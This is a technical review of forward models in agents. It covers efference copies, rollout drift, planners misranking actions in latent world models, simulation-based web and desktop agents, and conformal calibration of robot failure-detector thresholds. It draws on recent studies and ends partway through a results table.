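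In *Efficient VLA Reinforcement Learning via Subchunk Rollouts in Latent World Models* (2026), researchers replayed recorded robot commands through a model of the LeWorldModel type. Its predictions deviated substantially from step 50 in several recordings and were badly corrupted by step 100 in all three recordings of long tasks. A model the researchers had trained for long rollouts drifted less. Text predictions also drift. *PatchWorld* (2026) notes that small wording errors can compound when each predicted reply becomes part of the next input.

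Engineers often keep rollouts short. *World Models* (2026), a survey, cites a bound on how far an agent's real reward can differ from the reward its model predicts, which grows in proportion to both the length of the rollout and the one-step error. Engineers can also train several models and distrust any prediction on which they disagree. A method in *Reinforcement Learning* (2026) predicts a whole sequence at once, so that no prediction is used as input for another. *Long-Horizon Model-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning Without Explicit Conservatism* (2025) made long rollouts workable by using 100 models, where an earlier system had used five, and layer normalisation, which rescales the activity inside each network. *A Definition and Roadmap for World Models* still concludes that no remedy so far eliminates the problem.

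A comparator usually needs to predict only one step at a time, whereas a planner needs long rollouts to judge the future. After each command, the agent can drop its old prediction and predict the next step from the new observation, which is called re-anchoring. In the example above, re-anchoring keeps the chance of a correct prediction at 98% for each step, however long the task lasts. If the sensors are noisy, the agent can blend the observation with the prediction, as a Kalman filter does.

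A robot policy that issues an action chunk of ten commands uses no new camera images until the chunk ends. The forward model can still re-anchor on every image, because it needs only the latest observation and the next command in the chunk. If it re-anchored only at the end of the chunk, its chance of predicting all ten steps correctly would fall to 82%.

A designer can use the "compounding ratio" from *SkyJEPA* (2026), a paper on quadrotor drones, to estimate how much re-anchoring helps. The ratio compares a model's error when it runs on its own predictions with its error when it receives true observations. The higher the ratio, the more the agent gains from taking new observations.

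Frequent re-anchoring can also hide a slow fault. If the gripper slips by 0.1 cm at every step, each error is tiny, but the cup is 2 cm out of place after 20 steps. To catch slow faults, an agent should also keep an older prediction and compare it with the latest observation, although this prediction will contain more accumulated model error.

### What the efference copy adds

A model that doesn't receive the agent's command has the same problem as the model of the sticking cup. If the robot pushes the cup 10 cm on half of all steps and leaves it alone on the other half, the best single prediction is again 5 cm, which is always wrong. An efference copy removes this error because the only uncertainty was about what the robot would do.

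Ye (2026), in *From Prediction to Self*, measured the advantage of giving a predictor the agent's own action. The agent was a very small network that tracked four fluctuating signals and whose action shifted one of them. Ye trained one predictor that received the action and another that did not, and defined "agency gain" as the error without the action minus the error with it. Receiving the action reduced the error by about 84%, averaged over five runs. The advantage vanished when training led the network to repeat nearly the same action, because a predictor without the action could then learn the action's effect as a fixed part of the signal. A copy of the command is therefore informative only if the commands vary. The set-up was favourable because the action was simply added to the signal, and Ye's attempts to extend the approach to a two-dimensional grid failed.

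The forward model needs a copy of every command that can change what the sensors detect. Wilkins and Stathis recall the physicist Hermann von Helmholtz's observation that the world seems to move when people press gently on an eye with a finger, but not when the eye muscles turn the eye. A robot has a similar problem if its forward model receives the commands for its arm but not those for the wheels that shake its camera.

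An efference copy does not by itself separate self-caused from external change. A model that has learned about the conveyor belt predicts the cup's total movement, but not how much of it comes from the arm and how much from the belt. Some roboticists have tried to solve this by training the model in environments where only the robot causes changes, so that any later prediction error counts as exafference. Wilkins and Stathis object that such environments are hard to create, and that the choice of environment then determines which changes count as the agent's own. This is why the two-legged robot treated gravity as an effect of its own actions.

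### Learning by contrast with doing nothing

The alternative that Wilkins and Stathis proposed in 2023 turns their comparison with a null action into a training algorithm. A network f receives an observation x and an action a, and predicts how the observation will change. The algorithm queries it once with the real action and once with the null action ∅:

external effect = f(x, ∅)

self-caused effect = f(x, a) − f(x, ∅)

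It then adds the two effects and trains the network on the squared difference between their sum and the actual change. The f(x, ∅) terms cancel in the sum, leaving f(x, a), so this is the ordinary loss for a forward model that receives the action. The separation comes entirely from the extra query, f(x, ∅), so a designer who already has such a model can get it with little extra work, as long as the log contains enough moments in which the agent did nothing.

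Wilkins and Stathis tried the method in three simulations. In one, a cart had to balance a pole, and the method correctly treated the pull of gravity as external. In the Atari game *Freeway*, where a chicken crosses a busy road, it separated the chicken's movement from the traffic. The hardest test placed an agent on a rotating platform. When the agent turned one way and the platform turned the other, their effects on the view cancelled out, but the method estimated both. The platform's colour indicated which way it would turn next, which made the task easier than the real problem.

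The method covers only an action's effect on the next observation. It also needs an action that amounts to doing nothing. In a video game the player can let go of the controller, but a drone that stops its rotors falls. Its designer would have to use hovering as the baseline, and "self-caused" would then mean "different from what would have happened if the drone had hovered".

Later work has focused more on comparing actions with each other. Wang and colleagues call a model controllable if, on held-out data, its predictions for different actions differ in the same way as the real outcomes. This test does not need a case where the agent does nothing. A model can fail it despite a low average error. *Action-Consequence Alignment for Reliable Planning and Self-Improving in Latent World Models* (2026) reports lower errors when the model is given a mismatched action than when it is given the matching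 one.

### Commands as predictions

Active inference is a theory in which the brain both perceives and acts to reduce prediction error. Many of its supporters doubt that agents need an efference copy. Ciria, Schillaci and colleagues (2021) set out the argument in *Predictive Processing in Cognitive Robotics*. The brain predicts the sensations that a movement should produce, such as the feeling of an arm stretched out towards a cup. The arm is not there yet, so there is a prediction error, and reflexes move the arm until the error is gone. The prediction replaces the command that an inverse model would compute, so there is no separate command to copy.

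The main attraction of this scheme is that the agent does not have to learn an inverse model. Learning one is hard because many different commands can produce the same outcome. Roboticists have not examined the idea much. Only six of the 18 robot studies that Ciria and colleagues list discuss the need for an inverse model.

Scherr, Guo and Moraitis (2022), in *Self-Supervised Learning Through Efference Copies*, argue instead that forward models rely on access to motor commands, which efference copies provide. The copy also serves as a training label, they say, so nobody has to label the data by hand. To show this, they treated cropping or flipping an image as a movement and trained a network to identify which change had turned one view into another. On a test with 100 kinds of image, the network reached 71.9% accuracy, compared with 70.8% for a similar method without the copy. The gain is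 small, and cropping an image is very different from a physical movement such as moving an arm.

*Active inference for action-unaware agents* (2025) compared ten "action-aware" agents, which had a record of their past actions, with ten "action-unaware" agents, which had to infer those actions from their observations. All the agents learned how each possible action would change their position. The paper measured the share of each group that reached a goal in each episode.

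In a T-shaped maze with four time steps per episode, the action-aware agents succeeded consistently from episode 33, apart from a few drops. The action-unaware agents did so from episode 36, and made slightly more mistakes overall. In a 3 × 3 grid, the success rate first reached 100% in episode 37 for the action-aware agents and episode 38 for the action-unaware agents. Both groups' success rates then fell below 50% in some episodes, and those of the action-unaware agents dropped further.

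The action-unaware agents did nearly as well, but the tasks made their actions easy to infer. Each move always had the same effect, the agents could see exactly where they were, and nothing else in the maze moved. An agent that finds itself one square further left can therefore infer that it moved left. It could not infer this on a conveyor belt, because the belt might have carried it there. The simulations thus leave out the main problem that an efference copy is supposed to solve. They also measured success at reaching a goal, which is weak evidence of how well an agent would detect its own errors.

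Inferring past actions also takes far more computation than knowing them. An action-unaware agent has to compare what it has seen with every sequence of actions it might be following. With four possible moves, there are 64 sequences of three moves, 256 of four and about a million of ten. An action-aware agent checks only the sequence it carried out. For n past states and m possible sequences, the work of interpreting the past grows with n for an action-aware agent and with n × m for an action-unaware one. *Active inference for action-unaware agents* acknowledges that this extra computation currently prevents such agents from scaling to larger simulations.

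*Active inference for action-unaware agents* argues that storing one's own predictions comes close to keeping an efference copy. A supporter of active inference could object that even the action-aware agents have no efference copy, since they store a prediction. For an engineer, the two differ mostly in name. Suppose the robot sends its elbow motor a target angle of 40 degrees, and the motor's own controller supplies the torque. That target is both a predicted sensation and a command. A forward model that receives a copy of it can learn that the elbow stops at 37 degrees when the cup is full.

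### When to leave the command out

An artificial agent can usually keep a copy of its own command easily, because the software that computed the command already has it and storing it takes only a few numbers per step. If a machine always issues the same command, the copy doesn't improve error detection, as Ye's result suggests. In less obvious cases, a designer can test whether the copy helps by shuffling the commands and checking whether error detection gets worse.

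The best reason to leave the command out is a shortage of data, but this justifies leaving it out for only part of the training. *A Definition and Roadmap for World Models* points out that internet video is abundant but rarely records the actions behind what it shows, while robot logs that include commands are scarce. A designer can first train a model on video, so that it learns how objects fall and roll, and then add the command in a shorter round of training on the robot's own log.

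A company that monitors somebody else's robot may have no access to the robot's commands, or may have reason to distrust the command log. It can still train a model on the camera images alone. That model could flag a cup that appears to pass through the table, but if the cup stayed where it was, the model could not distinguish a failed push from a decision not to push.

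## Choosing actions by their predicted outcomes

A forward model that takes the agent's commands as input can also predict the outcomes of commands the agent has not sent yet, so the agent can use it to choose between actions. The agent proposes several sequences of actions, predicts the outcome of each, scores the outcomes against the goal, and carries out the first step of the best sequence. It then observes the result and repeats the procedure. Control engineers call this model predictive control.

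The search replaces an inverse model, which would compute the right push directly. A planner tries many pushes in the forward model and keeps the one whose predicted outcome is closest to 10 cm.

A robot can push in any direction with any force, so it cannot try every candidate. The cross-entropy method, a common way to narrow the search, samples action sequences at random, keeps the best few, and samples the next batch near them. In the simulated tasks of *Action-Consequence Alignment for Reliable Planning and Self-Improving in Latent World Models*, the planner sampled 300 sequences and kept the best 30 in each of 30 rounds. A single plan therefore took 45,000 predictions, for 9,000 sequences of five steps each.

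Carrying out only the first step of a plan limits the harm from a bad prediction, but it requires a new search after every step. Some planners save time by carrying out several steps, or the whole plan, before searching again.

### How a small error can reverse a choice

Suppose the cup has to move 10 cm and the robot is choosing between a gentle push and a firm one. Its forward model underestimates both pushes by 1 cm (all figures in centimetres):

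| Push | Real distance | Predicted distance | Real goal error | Predicted goal error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gentle | 9 | 8 | 1 | 2 |
| Firm | 12 | 11 | 2 | 1 |

The robot picks the firm push, which leaves the cup twice as far from the goal as the gentle one would have.

A much larger error can be harmless. If the gentle push really moved the cup 7 cm and the firm one 9 cm, a model that underestimated both by 4 cm would predict 3 cm and 5 cm, and would still correctly rank the firm push as closer to the goal. The average prediction error is therefore a poor guide to how well a planner will choose, because errors affect the choice only if they change the order of the candidates.

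If every predicted score is within ε of the real score, the planner's choice is at most 2ε worse than the best candidate. In the example, ε is 1 cm, so the robot's choice could be up to 2 cm worse than the best candidate, and it is actually 1 cm worse. But this limit depends on the error in the score, and a small error in the predicted distance can cause a large error in the score. If the table ended at 11.5 cm, the model would predict that the firm push leaves the cup on the table, but the cup would fall off.

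Searching through more candidate actions can make a planner more vulnerable to errors in its model. Suppose a hundred different pushes would all leave the cup 3 cm from the goal, and the model's prediction for each is off by up to 1 cm in either direction. The planner will choose a push predicted to end about 2 cm from the goal, because it selects the candidate the model overrates most. Decision analysts call this the optimizer's curse.

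### Models that prefer the wrong action

*Action-Consequence Alignment* checked whether trained forward models misrank actions in this way. It used two models that predict learned features, LeWorldModel and SMWM. SMWM also learns to infer which action came between two observations, which keeps its features from collapsing. The four simulated tasks were moving a dot through a doorway into another room (TwoRoom), bending a two-jointed arm into a target position (Reacher), pushing a T-shaped block (Push-T) and placing a cube with a gripper (OGBench-Cube).

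Each step in a training log contains an action and the observation that followed it. If that observation becomes the goal, the recorded action is a perfect choice, because it led there. The planner's score for any action a is then the same quantity as the prediction error:

error(a) = ‖P(z, a) − z′‖²

Here z stands for the features of the current observation, z′ for the features of the recorded outcome, and P for the predictor. With a good model, the recorded action should have the lowest error or tie with other actions that have the same effect.

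The researchers altered each recorded action slightly, in the direction that should lower the model's predicted error fastest, and checked whether that error fell. They did this for 10,000 steps per task with three sizes of alteration. Larger alterations generally lowered the error less often, but in several combinations of model and task even the largest lowered it in a substantial share of cases. For each setting, they then carried out 1,000 of the actions with lower predicted error from the same simulator state. On average these actions missed the target, and by more when the alteration was larger, even though the models had scored them better than the recorded actions that hit it.

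This result was partly inevitable. No alternative could beat an action that reaches the target exactly, but nearly any imperfect model will rank some very similar action above it. The misses matter if they are large enough to spoil a plan, and only planning tests can show whether they are.

An ideal predictor would not make this mistake on average. If μ(a) is the average outcome of action a, and a* is the recorded action, then for such a predictor

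expected error(a) − expected error(a*) = ‖μ(a) − μ(a*)‖²

This is never negative. Randomness in the outcome adds the same amount to both errors and cancels out.

In the planning tests, the gap between predicting well and choosing well was extreme for models trained only to reduce prediction error. They succeeded on 11% of the Reacher tasks, while choosing actions at random succeeded on 14%. Their training does not prevent the features from collapsing, and when the features collapse, every action looks equally good.

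### Training the model to rank actions

The remedy in *Action-Consequence Alignment* is an extra term in the training loss. For each batch of recorded steps, training finds an altered action â for every recorded action a*, using the same kind of search as before, and adds a penalty:

penalty = max(0, average of [error(a*) − error(â)])

If the recorded actions have an average error of 0.5 and the altered ones 0.4, the penalty is 0.1. If the altered ones average 0.6 instead, the penalty is zero. The robot never has to carry out the altered actions, because the penalty relies only on the recorded action having led to the recorded outcome. A model that ignored actions would receive no penalty, since both errors would be equal. Training therefore still needs the ordinary prediction loss.

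The added term raised the success rate in every setting the researchers tried. The table gives four of them (in per cent):

| Task | LeWorldModel | LeWorldModel with the term | SMWM | SMWM with the term |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TwoRoom, strict | 73.8 | 79.4 | 82.0 | 95.8 |
| Reacher | 67.0 | 72.0 | 66.0 | 71.4 |
| Push-T | 81.0 | 83.2 | 81.4 | 84.4 |
| OGBench-Cube, strict | 30.8 | 34.0 | 66.2 | 72.4 |

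In the strict version of TwoRoom, the goal is always in the other room, and the dot must pass through the doorway without cutting through the wall. The strict cube task also checks the cube's orientation and requires the cube to stay briefly in its target pose.

The 13.8-point gain on strict TwoRoom is far larger than the spread of two to three points between repeated runs of the planner. The gains on Push-T are about as large as that spread. The repeated runs all used the same trained model, so they don't show how much the benefit would vary between training runs. The researchers also tuned the new term's two settings for each task, while the baselines kept their developers' recommended settings.

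In these tests the agent carried out a plan of 25 small steps and had time for one more plan. With only one plan and half the time, SMWM's success on strict TwoRoom fell to 25.8% without the added term and 67.2% with it. The term raised success by about 41 points when the agent had no chance to correct itself, and by about 14 when it had one. On Reacher the two gains were much closer, at 6.2 and 5.4 points.

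The choice of altered actions in training also matters. In a test with 5% of the data, the full method raised success on the ordinary cube task from 65.4% to 74.0%, while altering actions in random directions raised it to only 66.8%. The same search can guide data collection. When the researchers carried out actions that the model wrongly rated highly and added the real outcomes to the training data, planning improved more than with randomly altered actions. A designer with limited robot time could use that time to test the actions that the planner overrates.

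### Web agents that simulate before acting

An agent that uses websites rarely has a numerical distance to its goal that it can minimise. If somebody asks it to find the cheapest red bicycle on a site, it cannot measure its progress by subtracting one page from another. Designers therefore often have a language model propose a few actions, describe the page each would lead to, and judge which page would be most useful for the task. A mistake in any of these steps can lead to a bad choice.

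*World-Model-Augmented Web Agents with Action Correction* (Shen, Hu and colleagues, 2026) adds a way to reject every candidate action. An ordinary planner has to carry out the best of its candidates even if they are all bad. Here, the judge gives each predicted page a score of 0, 0.5 or 1. If no score reaches a set threshold, the judge's reasons go back to the part of the agent that proposes actions, which then proposes new ones. The forward model also gives advice before the agent proposes anything, when the agent seems to need it.

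With Qwen3-VL-Plus as the language model, the agent completed 24.5% of 233 tasks from VisualWebArena, a set of working copies of websites. A plain agent that made no predictions and WebDreamer, an earlier design that simulates the candidate actions and picks the best, each completed 22.7%. The difference is about four tasks, which could easily be chance. On Online-Mind2Web, which has 300 tasks on live websites, the plain agent completed 12.7%, WebDreamer 14.7% and the new design 16.0%.

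The clearest gain came with a different language model, GLM-4.5v, on 56 tasks involving classified advertisements. The plain agent completed 21.4% of them, WebDreamer 33.9% and the new design 37.5%. Most of the improvement came from simulating outcomes at all, since WebDreamer completed seven more tasks than the plain agent and the new design only two more than WebDreamer. With Qwen3-VL-Plus, WebDreamer completed only one more task than the plain agent, so the benefit of simulation on these tasks depended heavily on the language model.

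### Exact predictions that did not help

Inaccurate predictions are one possible reason for such modest gains. Two other groups removed that possibility by giving agents exact predictions.

In *Current Agents Fail to Leverage World Model as Tool for Foresight*, Qian, Acikgoz and colleagues (2026) let nine models decide when to simulate an action. The models included GPT-4o, GPT-5, two versions of Llama 4 and three of Qwen2.5-VL. The tasks were crossing an icy grid without falling in, finding a place in a building, moving objects with a robot arm, and pushing boxes in the puzzle game Sokoban. The simulator was a copy of the environment, so its predictions were always correct.

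In tests by Qian and colleagues, access to a simulator lowered the average success rate of six models, left one unchanged and raised two, GPT-5 and GPT-5-mini, by one or two percentage points. Llama 4 Maverick used the simulator in nearly every task, and its success rate fell from 35% to 27%. GPT-5 used it in 21% of tasks, and the smallest Qwen model in 7%. Requiring the models to simulate before acting made the results even worse. On a separate set of questions about images, where the simulator was a video generator, GPT-5 never used it.

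Planning works by comparing several candidate actions, but many agents often simulated a single idea to confirm it, or kept simulating and replanning without making progress. Agents succeeded less often in tasks where they called the simulator more, though this may be because harder tasks prompt more calls. The turn limit may also have contributed, because in the procedure that Qian and colleagues describe, each simulated action uses up one of a limited number of turns, leaving fewer for real actions. The models are also much weaker than current ones, and the only two that improved belonged to the newest family in the study.

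Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Computer-Use Agents Gain Little Benefit from a World Model*, built the comparison into the agent instead of leaving it optional. At every step, their agent proposed three actions and a judge chose one. To get exact predictions, they saved the computer's state, carried out each action, took a screenshot and restored the saved state. For longer predictions, the agent took one or two more steps after each proposed action. They compared these screenshots with text predictions by a language model, and they gave some agents a tutorial for the task.

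These are the success rates of Qwen3-VL-32B on 360 everyday desktop tasks, with up to 15 actions per task and predictions two steps ahead (in per cent):

| | No predictions | Text predictions | Real future screenshots |
|---|---|---|---|
| No tutorial | 43.8 | 44.9 | 48.0 |
| Tutorial | 51.7 | 50.1 | 51.6 |

Without a tutorial, seeing real screenshots from two steps ahead added 4.2 points, or 3.2 when the agent could take up to 50 actions. Seeing only one step ahead made almost no difference. With a tutorial, even real screenshots brought no significant improvement. The same was true on 169 tasks with scientific software. On those tasks, the tutorial alone raised the success rate of a newer model, Qwen3.8-27B, from 30.4% to 48.3%, and adding screenshots from three steps ahead brought it to 49.9%.

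The tutorial probably gave the agent much of the information that a prediction would have, since it describes which button to press and often what should appear afterwards. It also takes less computation. Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash wrote most of the tutorials after searching the web, once for each task, whereas looking three steps ahead with three candidates requires nine predicted screens for every action.

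Nguyen and colleagues then used Gemini to sort 2,116 failed attempts in which the agent had both a tutorial and real future screenshots. Most often, the agent stopped too early because it misjudged whether it had finished the task. In the next most common failure, the judge failed to identify which candidate action made progress and often picked one that had already failed. A more accurate forward model would not fix either problem. The screenshots did help in some cases where the tutorial left out a step, especially when an action had an obvious effect on the screen, such as a new file appearing.

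All the judges in this study were general-purpose models from one family, not specially trained for the task. A judge trained to interpret predicted screens might benefit more from them.

### Planning when others also act

When nobody else is using a computer, an agent can find out exactly what an action would do there by trying it first in a copy of the environment. This is impossible when the result also depends on what other people decide at the same moment.

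Ni, Liu and colleagues (2026) studied this in *From Single-Actor Environments to Multi-Actor Event Worlds*, using the board game Diplomacy, in which seven players write their orders in secret and then reveal them together. A language model served as the forward model, predicting the next board. The researchers tested two versions of OpenAI's GPT-6 and two small Qwen3 models that they had trained on records of human games.

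DipNet, an older program that imitates human players, chose the orders. A game counted as a success if DipNet held at least as many supply centres after ten phases as at the start. In the real game engine, DipNet succeeded from 65.0% of 500 starting positions. It succeeded 83.6% of the time when GPT-6-Sol simulated the game, receiving only DipNet's orders and predicting the other players' moves. When Ni and colleagues replayed DipNet's orders from the simulated games in the real engine, only 39.8% of the games succeeded.

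The engine's opponents always responded to a given board in the same way, so plans from a perfect simulator would have succeeded just as often on replay. The shortfall from 65.0% therefore comes from wrong predictions. However, DipNet could not observe the board between moves during the replay. An agent that replanned after every phase would have a smaller shortfall, because its errors would not build up over ten phases.

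The main difficulty was anticipating the other players. The larger Qwen3 model predicted the whole next board correctly 65.1% of the time when given every player's orders, but only 20.8% of the time when given one player's orders. With one player's orders, its accuracy was 1.8% in movement phases, when players' orders interact most. In those phases it did no better than a rule that carried out the player's own orders and left the other players' pieces in place. More training data and longer game histories helped little with this.

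Ni and colleagues also tested the usual planning loop, in which the agent compares up to ten sets of orders in each movement phase and carries out the one with the best predicted outcome. When the trained model was given the other players' orders, comparing more candidates led to more captured centres, and the agent did nearly as well as when it planned with the real engine. When the model was given only the agent's own orders, the predicted gain rose with the number of candidates but the real gain hardly changed, an example of the optimizer's curse. A real player never sees the other orders in advance, so the first result shows only how much better predictions of other players' orders would help.

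Knowing what other people do improves predictions more for some actions than for others. The same study used trading records from Polymarket, where people bet on future events. When the agent did nothing, knowing the other traders' orders made a small trained model about 22 percentage points more accurate at predicting the direction of the price. The improvement was only about one point when the agent placed a large order. A forward model can predict the results of an action fairly well if that action is the main cause of what happens next.

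### Using predictions in training

A forward model can also improve an agent's choices without being run before every action. *Qwen-AgentWorld* trained a language model with 35 billion parameters to predict the next reply from a computer environment, then used the same model as an agent. Its success rate rose from 33.3% to 39.6% on Terminal-Bench 2.0, a set of command-line tasks, and from 64.5% to 67.9% on SWE-Bench Verified, a set of real software bugs. The model also improved on three benchmarks covering types of tasks that the prediction training had not included.

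The agent made its predictions in its own reasoning rather than consulting a separate simulator, and the share that were correct rose from 69.9% to 78.3%. In one task, the agent had to set up a mailing list, but the mail server rejected messages to the list because it did not recognise the address. Before the training, the agent wrongly predicted that changing the routing rules would be enough, and it ran out of time. Afterwards, it correctly predicted that the server would reject the address before the server checked the routing rules, so it added the address to the server's list of recipients.

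This is good evidence that learning to predict makes a better agent, but weaker evidence that the agent succeeds because it predicts before acting. The same training could have taught it more about how mail servers and other programs work, which would also improve the actions it first proposes. Comparing the agent with the same model before the extra training cannot separate these explanations.

An agent can also practice in a separate simulator. *Qwen-AgentWorld* trained a search agent entirely on invented websites and facts, which raised its score on a web research benchmark from 34.0 to 50.3. Training with a live search engine gave a score of 45.6. The simulator had instructions to leave full answers out of its search results, so the agent had to open pages and read them. Such instructions seem to matter a good deal. On another benchmark, Tool Decathlon, practice in a simulator without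 them lowered the success rate from 32.4% to 31.5%, while practice with them raised it to 36.1%.

Ni and colleagues found a similar benefit in Diplomacy, even though the plans made inside their models were poor. A small policy that learned from 1,000 real games succeeded from 47.5% of 200 starting positions. Adding 1,000 imagined games raised this to 53.5%, nearly as much as adding 1,000 real ones (54.0%). A policy that started from a model already trained to predict the game reached 59.5% with only the first 1,000 real games.

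### When planning is worth its cost

In the robot simulations, the score was a simple distance between features, so a better forward model led directly to better choices. In the desktop tasks, the predictions were already perfect and the judge was the weak point. In Diplomacy, supply centres were easy to count, but the model could not predict the count because it could not predict the other players' moves. Improving the forward model is therefore worthwhile only in the robot simulations and in Diplomacy, where it would have to predict the other players better.

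Planning also helps only when it gives the agent information it does not already have. This is the simplest explanation for why exact screenshots helped agents without a tutorial but not agents with one. It also makes planning less useful for routine tasks, where the first action the policy proposes is usually right, than for unfamiliar ones.

A designer can find an agent's weak point before building a better forward model. If the designer can copy the environment, the agent can first plan with exact outcomes, as in the studies by Qian and Nguyen. If its success rate does not rise, the problem is in the candidate actions or in how the agent judges their outcomes. If it does rise, the designer can substitute the learned model and measure how much of the gain remains. Average prediction error on recorded data cannot replace this test, because a planner tends to select actions that the model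 overrates, and these may differ from the actions that somebody chose to take in the recorded data.

The same bias affects error detection. An agent that plans has already predicted the outcome of the action it chooses, so a comparator can reuse that prediction with almost no extra computation. But the planner chose the action partly because its predicted outcome was so good, so real outcomes will tend to be worse than predicted even when nothing has broken. A designer measuring the normal size of prediction errors should therefore use actions that the planner chose.

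## Setting the comparator's alarm threshold

Even a good forward model makes small errors at every step, so a comparator needs a threshold that separates ordinary errors from alarms. If the threshold is too low, the robot keeps stopping when nothing is wrong, and if it is too high, the alarm comes only after the cup has hit the floor.

### From prediction error to alarm

A typical detector begins with the size of the prediction error, d, in physical units or learned features. It then standardises d, using the mean μ and standard deviation σ of the same error on successful runs:

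z = (d − μ) / σ

Suppose the cup robot's predictions are off by 0.4 cm on average during successful pushes, with a standard deviation of 0.2 cm. When the arm moves through free air, they are off by 0.1 cm on average, with a standard deviation of 0.05 cm. An error of 0.8 cm during a push gives z = 2, while an error of 0.3 cm in free air gives z = 4, so the smaller error is more suspicious. Predictions further ahead are usually less accurate, so each prediction length needs its own mean and standard deviation.

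A single large z is weak evidence of a fault, because a passing shadow can produce the same value. The detector therefore averages z over several steps and compares the average with the threshold. If the errors are independent, the average of four values has half the standard deviation of one, so four values averaging 1.5 are as unusual as a single value of 3. But averaging delays the alarm, since a sudden fault has to last several steps before it dominates the average.

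A detector's accuracy can depend heavily on how it measures prediction error. *Failure Detection for Surgical Robot Imitation Policies via Flow-Matching World Modeling* (Huang, Cai and colleagues, 2026) compares different scores computed from the same forward model, which was trained on successful demonstrations of four surgical tasks, two in simulation and two on a real surgical robot. The plain prediction error, using a camera on the robot's wrist, caught 19.7% of 320 failed runs and raised false alarms in 7.5% of 80 successful ones. A score that allowed for normal variation in the outcome caught 95.6% of the failures and raised false alarms in 2.5% of the successes.

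Their model generates possible outcomes by transforming random noise, and the better score comes from running this transformation backwards from the observed outcome. A normal outcome leads back to typical noise, and an abnormal one to noise far from the average. The plain error probably does badly because some normal outcomes are far from any single prediction, as with a cup that either slides 10 cm or sticks. The threshold then has to be high, so it misses many real faults.

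Removing the robot's commands from the model reduced detection from 95.6% to 83.4%. With a fixed camera further away, the detector caught fewer than half of the failures whether or not it received the commands. In these tests, then, camera position mattered more than the efference copy.

### False alarms over a whole run

Suppose a designer sets the threshold so that only 1% of the steps in successful runs exceed it. If a run has 200 steps and the errors are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm is

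1 − 0.99²⁰⁰ ≈ 87%

To hold that chance to 5%, the false-alarm rate per step would have to be

1 − 0.95^(1/200) ≈ 0.026%

or about one step in 3,900. If the scores followed a bell curve, the threshold would have to rise from about 2.3 to 3.5 standard deviations. Real errors often have more extreme values than a bell curve does, so even the higher threshold might not be enough.

The errors are not independent either. A shadow that confuses the camera at one step is probably still there at the next, so false alarms come in clusters. *CheckVLA* (Liu, Sun et al., 2026) describes a detector for household robots whose score was above the threshold at about 1.1% of steps in successful runs, which lasted 390 steps on average. If the errors had been independent, about 99% of successful runs would have contained a false alarm, but only 4.8% did. A designer who relied on the formula would have set the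 threshold much too high and missed failures as a result.

### Calibrating on whole runs

Conformal calibration avoids both assumptions by treating each run as a single data point. The designer collects n successful runs that played no part in training, records the highest score in each, and sorts these peaks from lowest to highest. For a target false-alarm rate α, the threshold is the peak at position

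k = ⌈(n + 1)(1 − α)⌉

where the brackets mean rounding up. Huang and colleagues used 19 successful runs for each task and a target of 5%. Since 20 × 0.95 = 19, their threshold was the highest of the 19 peaks. If the next successful run comes from the same conditions, its peak is equally likely to take any of the 20 places in the combined ranking. It therefore has a one in 20 chance of being the highest and causing a false alarm. This holds whatever the distribution of the errors and however strongly neighbouring steps depend on each other. With fewer than 19 runs, k is larger than n, and no finite threshold guarantees 5%.

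The "+ 1" matters when there are few runs. With 20 runs, the corrected formula selects the highest peak. Without the correction, it would select the second highest, because 95% of 20 is 19, and about 9.5% of successful runs would trigger false alarms. *Robot-WATCHDOG* (2026) leaves out the correction and therefore treats its false-alarm rate as approximate.

The threshold can also change during the task, since errors are normally larger when the gripper touches something than when it moves freely. Liu and colleagues use

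δₜ = μₜ + qσₜ

where μₜ and σₜ are the mean and standard deviation of the score at step t in successful runs. Calibration then sets only q, using the largest standardised score from each run.

The guarantee covers only false alarms. A detector that never raised an alarm would satisfy it, so designers have to measure separately how many failures their detector catches.

It is also an average over many possible calibrations. With 19 runs and a 5% target, there is a roughly 14% chance (0.9¹⁹) that the detector's real false-alarm rate is above 10%. Using more runs reduces this risk. Liu and colleagues used 400 runs for each trained system, so the real rate is likely to be within about two percentage points of the target.

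The assumption most likely to fail is that new runs resemble the calibration runs. *Foundational World Models Accurately Detect Bimanual Manipulator Failures* (2026) warns that worn hardware, drifting sensors and changes in the surroundings can all invalidate the threshold. *SAFECAST* (2026) found that training and calibrating the detector under deliberately altered conditions can make it more robust. But no calibration covers what happens after the first alarm, because once the robot changes its plan, it no longer behaves as it did in the calibration runs.

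### A test in simulated kitchens

The robot policy in *CheckVLA* carries out actions in chunks of 50, at ten per second, so it can act for five seconds without using a new image. The detector's forward model starts again from each new image and uses the upcoming actions to predict the features of the next few images. A small network then combines the errors of the last 32 steps into a risk score. If the score crosses the threshold, the policy rewrites the rest of the chunk. The network learned from failed and deliberately disturbed runs as well as successful ones, so the detector is more than a plain comparator.

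Detection rates for such systems can be misleading. If successful runs stop as soon as the task is done and failed runs continue until time runs out, an alarm that goes off late will catch nearly every failure. Li, Fan and colleagues (2026) demonstrated this in *EgoOddball* with a clock that had no sensor input. They measured balanced accuracy, the average of the share of failures flagged and the share of successes left alone. In 816 simulated runs, changing only the rule for when a run stops raised the clock's balanced accuracy from 50% (chance level) to 96.5%.

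Liu and colleagues use a stricter measure. An alarm counts only if it comes after something has gone wrong and early enough for new actions to begin while at least one of their repair methods could still save the task. They tested the detector on 1,080 runs in which they knocked the robot or an object, displaced a joint or moved an object. They measured false alarms on 1,800 undisturbed, successful runs, with a target of 5% (all figures in per cent):

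| Detector | Runs with a false alarm | Failures caught in time |
|---|---|---|
| Full detector | 4.8 | 77.9 |
| Forward model without the action | 5.3 | 48.6 |
| Forward model trained with shuffled actions | 5.1 | 37.9 |
| No re-anchoring on new images | 5.4 | 62.8 |
| Latest error only, without combining steps | 5.0 | 66.1 |
| Constant threshold, tuned by hand | 7.1 | 71.5 |

The full detector caught 29 percentage points more failures than the version without the action. *Foresight* (Zhang, Lu and colleagues, 2026) illustrates why the action helps. An object resting on a table is normal before the robot tries to grasp it, a sign of a missed grasp after a command to lift it, and correct after a command to put it down. Shuffled actions gave worse results than no actions, probably because a model trained on mismatched actions learns to make misleading predictions. The best simpler monitor,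 a classifier that read the policy's internal features without predicting outcomes, caught 68.6% of failures, about nine points fewer than the full detector.

On the benchmark's 50 standard tasks, with no deliberate disturbances, the full system succeeded in 36.1% of runs. A system that replanned at fixed intervals succeeded in 27.6%, with almost the same number of calls to the policy. The detector accounts for less than half of this gain of 8.5 points, as Liu and colleagues found by adding one component at a time:

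| System | Success (%) | Gain (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Replanning at fixed intervals | 27.6 | – |
| Replanning when the detector raises an alarm | 31.5 | 3.9 |
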